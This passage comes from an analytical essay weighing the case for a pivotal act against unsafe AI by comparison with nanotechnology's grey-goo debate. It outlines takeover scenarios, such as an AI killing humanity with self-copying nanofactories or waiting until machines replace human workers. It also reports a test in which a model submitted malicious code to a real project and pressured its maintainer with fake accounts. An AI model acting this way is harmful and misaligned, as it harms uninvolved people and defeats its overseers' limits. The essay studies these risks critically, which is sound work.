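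Bostrom also explains why it is dangerous to let many people act alone on their own judgement. If each of n developers has a chance p of wrongly concluding that the time has come for a drastic act, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

P(at least one acts) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is about 65 percent. A pivotal act is especially prone to this problem because its supporters expect a single developer to carry it out without asking everyone else.

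### Comparing the steps

The AI argument has the same six steps as Drexler's:

| Step | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | People can build free-living replicators | People can build AI that surpasses them at nearly everything |
| Harm | A single release could ruin the biosphere | A single uncontrolled AI could kill everyone |
| Spread | Others will build replicators, whatever one group decides | Others will build such an AI, whatever one company decides |
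| Defence lag | Dangerous replicators will come before a shield | Powerful AI will come before reliable ways to control it |
| Remedy | The leading force builds a shield and keeps its lead | The first developer with a safe AI uses it to stop the others |
| Urgency | The breakthrough is near enough to prepare for now | The breakthrough may be only a few years away, or less |

#### Capability and urgency

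The case for stopping unsafe AI is strongest on whether the technology is coming and how soon, which is where Drexler's case was weakest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes some 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

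The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

If the acceleration compounds, AI could advance a long way in a short time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about AI that fully takes over its own improvement, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration.

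Cotra and Mowshowitz are also making forecasts, and Yudkowsky's confident forecasts of a nanotechnological war failed badly. But Yudkowsky had no measured rate of progress towards an assembler on which to base his dates for nanotechnology, because there had been hardly any progress. Cotra and Mowshowitz start from a measured rate at a company whose products already do useful research. Their argument is weakest where it moves from well-defined tasks to everything else a superintelligence would need to do.

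#### Unsafe behaviour in existing models

Existing systems also provide evidence that some AI will be unsafe. In October 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that during one of its cybersecurity tests that July, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

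Researchers at the institute then replayed the situation in simulations, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) that Mythos 5 and several other models often went ahead with the attack even when they said, if asked directly, that it would harm real people.

This is good evidence that developers cannot yet rely on their models to stay within limits during long, difficult tasks. It is much weaker evidence that an AI will try to kill everyone, since Mythos 5 was pursuing the hacking task it had been given. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The premise that AI can cause extinction is therefore still hypothetical, even though AI has already acted unsafely.

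#### Nanotechnology as the AI's weapon

Yudkowsky's best-known account of how AI could kill everyone also depends on molecular nanotechnology. In it, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins, which assemble into a first nanofactory. The nanofactory builds diamond-like "bacteria" that run on sunlight, copy themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, enter people's blood and kill on a timer.

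Freitas had studied very similar solar-powered replicators in 2000, and Finney doubted at the time that anyone could build one from those four elements alone. The AI would have to get from ordinary proteins to diamond machinery, a step that Richard Jones doubted was possible and nobody has taken. It might design such machines far faster than people can, but it would still need experiments where its calculations were not good enough. In this scenario, the AI argument depends on the same unproven first premise as Drexler's.

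Yudkowsky presented nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a powerful AI could achieve, and expected that it might find something better. Engineered diseases, for example, would not require an assembler. Shvydun and colleagues consider an accidental outbreak so unlikely that grey goo would take malicious intent, and few people want to destroy all life. A hostile AI might have both the intent and the engineering skill, a combination missing from most accounts of grey goo.

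AI may also be the most likely way for dangerous nanotechnology to arrive soon. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research*, a post by someone with a relevant doctorate, gives a "wild guess" of a 1 to 2 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives within a couple of decades if transformative AI does not come first. The guess excludes scenarios where AI does decades of research in a year or two.

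In the same list, Yudkowsky compared defeat by a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead at once. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* replies that in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too by killing everyone. People run the power stations and repair the computers it needs. An AI that understood this would have to wait until machines could do the work, which might give people more time to notice what it was doing. General-purpose nanofactories would remove the need to wait, but the danger would then depend again on a technology that may be very hard to build.

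#### Spread

Drexler thought inspectors could not stop research on assemblers because it needed no rare materials or large plants. Training the most powerful AI models requires data centres full of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors would be much more likely to find these data centres than a molecular laboratory in a basement. A treaty to limit AI is therefore more feasible than one to limit assemblers would have been, and governments could enforce it without a superhuman AI.

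Yudkowsky answers that better software keeps reducing the number of chips a developer needs, so a treaty could only delay the danger. That is a serious limit, but a delay could be very valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control AI. Treaties are less useful once somebody has trained a dangerous model, because a model is a computer file that a thief could copy quickly, though running it would still take suitable chips.

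#### Defence lag and remedy

A developer can make an AI more powerful by training it until it gets better results. To make it safe, the developer has to know how it will behave in situations it has never encountered, including some where a failure would kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought people might solve this problem in a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts, but he expected them to get only one attempt with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

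Drexler hoped that fast automated engineering would shorten the defence lag for nanotechnology, and AI might do the same for AI safety. METR's evidence gives this hope some support because it suggests that AI can speed up research, but much of it comes from tasks with clear answers. If it is harder to tell whether a safety method has worked than whether a model has become more capable, AI could speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

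Bill Joy's objection that a shield could be as dangerous as the threat is stronger against a pivotal act. Freitas could at least design defensive machines that did not copy themselves. Yudkowsky argued that there is no equivalent for AI, because any system strong enough to stop all the others would also be strong enough to kill everyone. His main evidence was that nobody had named a pivotal act that a weak AI could perform. This is some evidence, but only a small community had looked for one, and only for a few years. He also ruled out measures that would only buy time, which is where weak systems would be most useful.

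The institute's findings are evidence that unsafe AI is dangerous, but they also weaken the case for using an AI to stop it. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by concluding that the maintainer was a simulated person, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. An AI directing machines around the world would have to identify its targets correctly and stay within its limits. If a model can justify crossing such limits in a test, a developer would need very strong evidence before trusting its successor with a pivotal act.

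### Does the argument prove too much?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning also leads to a clearly wrong conclusion. Nanotechnology is an obvious example to use in making this objection to the case for stopping unsafe AI. Aeon's *Techno-pipe dreams* says that people in the late 1990s thought grey goo might bring about humanity's downfall, as they now think superintelligent AI might. In the nanotechnology case, the reasoning led to proposals for a worldwide shield and, in Bostrom's 2002 version, for force against countries that refused controls. The world adopted neither, and no replicator has harmed anyone.

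The charge fails as a point about logic. Valid reasoning can lead to a bad recommendation if a premise is false. Nobody has built the replicators that the nanotechnology argument starts from, so its later steps have never been tested.

The charge is stronger as a warning about judgement. Several intelligent people found all six steps plausible and were wrong at least about the timing. An argument with many steps can feel more certain than it is. If each step independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 26 percent. If the evidence made Capability and Urgency certain for AI and left the other four at 80 percent, that chance would rise to 41 percent. The steps are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but good evidence for two steps cannot make up for weak evidence for the rest.

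Nuclear weapons are a better test, because people built them and they spread. The United States did not use its early monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. This suggests that the world can survive the spread of a catastrophic capability without one power suppressing all the others.

But avoiding nuclear war may have taken a good deal of luck. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a record of near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding it. Other scholars he cites think the risk was always very low. The comparison is also limited because a nuclear bomb doesn't choose its own targets and small groups still cannot make one.

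#### Why a false alarm may not carry over

Defenders of the AI argument can point out that the two technologies have developed differently. Molecular nanotechnology never had a large programme, whereas the biggest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI. Forty years have passed without assemblers, which should lower a forecast for them, but AI has had no comparable wait and its capabilities have grown quickly.

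This is a convincing reason not to dismiss AI risk because of grey goo, since a mistake about one technology is weak evidence about another when there is direct evidence about the second. It is a much weaker reason to accept the remedy. Money and rapid progress make it more likely that someone will build a powerful AI, but not that the first one will be safe or that its owner will use it well. Heavy spending by competing companies could even make both less likely by shortening the time for testing.

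#### How designs for a remedy age

Detailed plans for controlling a future technology tend to depend on guesses about what it will look like. The first Foresight Guidelines became outdated because they dealt with tiny replicators. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 also became outdated, because he expected a small group with volunteers to write a seed AI that would redesign its own program. The powerful AI of the 2020s came instead from large companies that trained neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and developers still cannot tell by inspecting a finished network how it will behave.

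The chip burner may become just as outdated. Taken literally, it would already miss the specialised chips that Google designs for its own AI, which are not GPUs. Yudkowsky meant it only as an illustration, so this is not much of a criticism of him, but it would be a serious problem for a government or company that built its strategy around one imagined act, especially one it could not safely rehearse.

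Supporters could answer that they need only the general aim of stopping dangerous AI and can choose the method later. This makes the argument harder to refute but also less useful. Until somebody names a method, nobody can compare its dangers with those of a treaty, slower development or better security at AI companies. Drexler at least described his shield in enough detail for Joy and Finney to find problems in it.

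#### Maynard's lesson from nanotechnology

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley draw a lesson from nanotechnology that does not involve a leading force. *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, their 2023 article in The Conversation, calls nanotechnology "the artificial intelligence of its time". Maynard helped lead the American government's work on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology in the early 2000s. He and Dudley recall public protests and a bombing campaign by environmental extremists against researchers. They credit the field's later success partly to years of work with a wide range of people, including many with no technical expertise, which produced shared standards and partnerships.

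They thought AI policy in 2023 was much more exclusive, with the White House consulting mainly company executives and the Senate mainly technical experts. They argue that people outside a field can often understand a technology's implications, even though they may not follow its details.

The nanotechnology that Maynard helped manage consisted mostly of particles and materials already in laboratories and products. Experts could test whether they were toxic, and companies could change them. His experience is a good guide to the many ordinary AI harms that people can observe and correct. It is less useful for a system that might cause an irreversible disaster the first time it failed, and wide consultation would not stop a developer reckless enough to ignore it.

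The lesson does apply to the pivotal act, though. A small group that used an AI to disable everyone else's computers would be deciding for billions of people who had never heard of the plan. Yudkowsky leaves out the public because, he argues, there might be no time and no acceptable alternative. Maynard and Dudley's approach would at least let outsiders challenge both claims before anyone acted on them.
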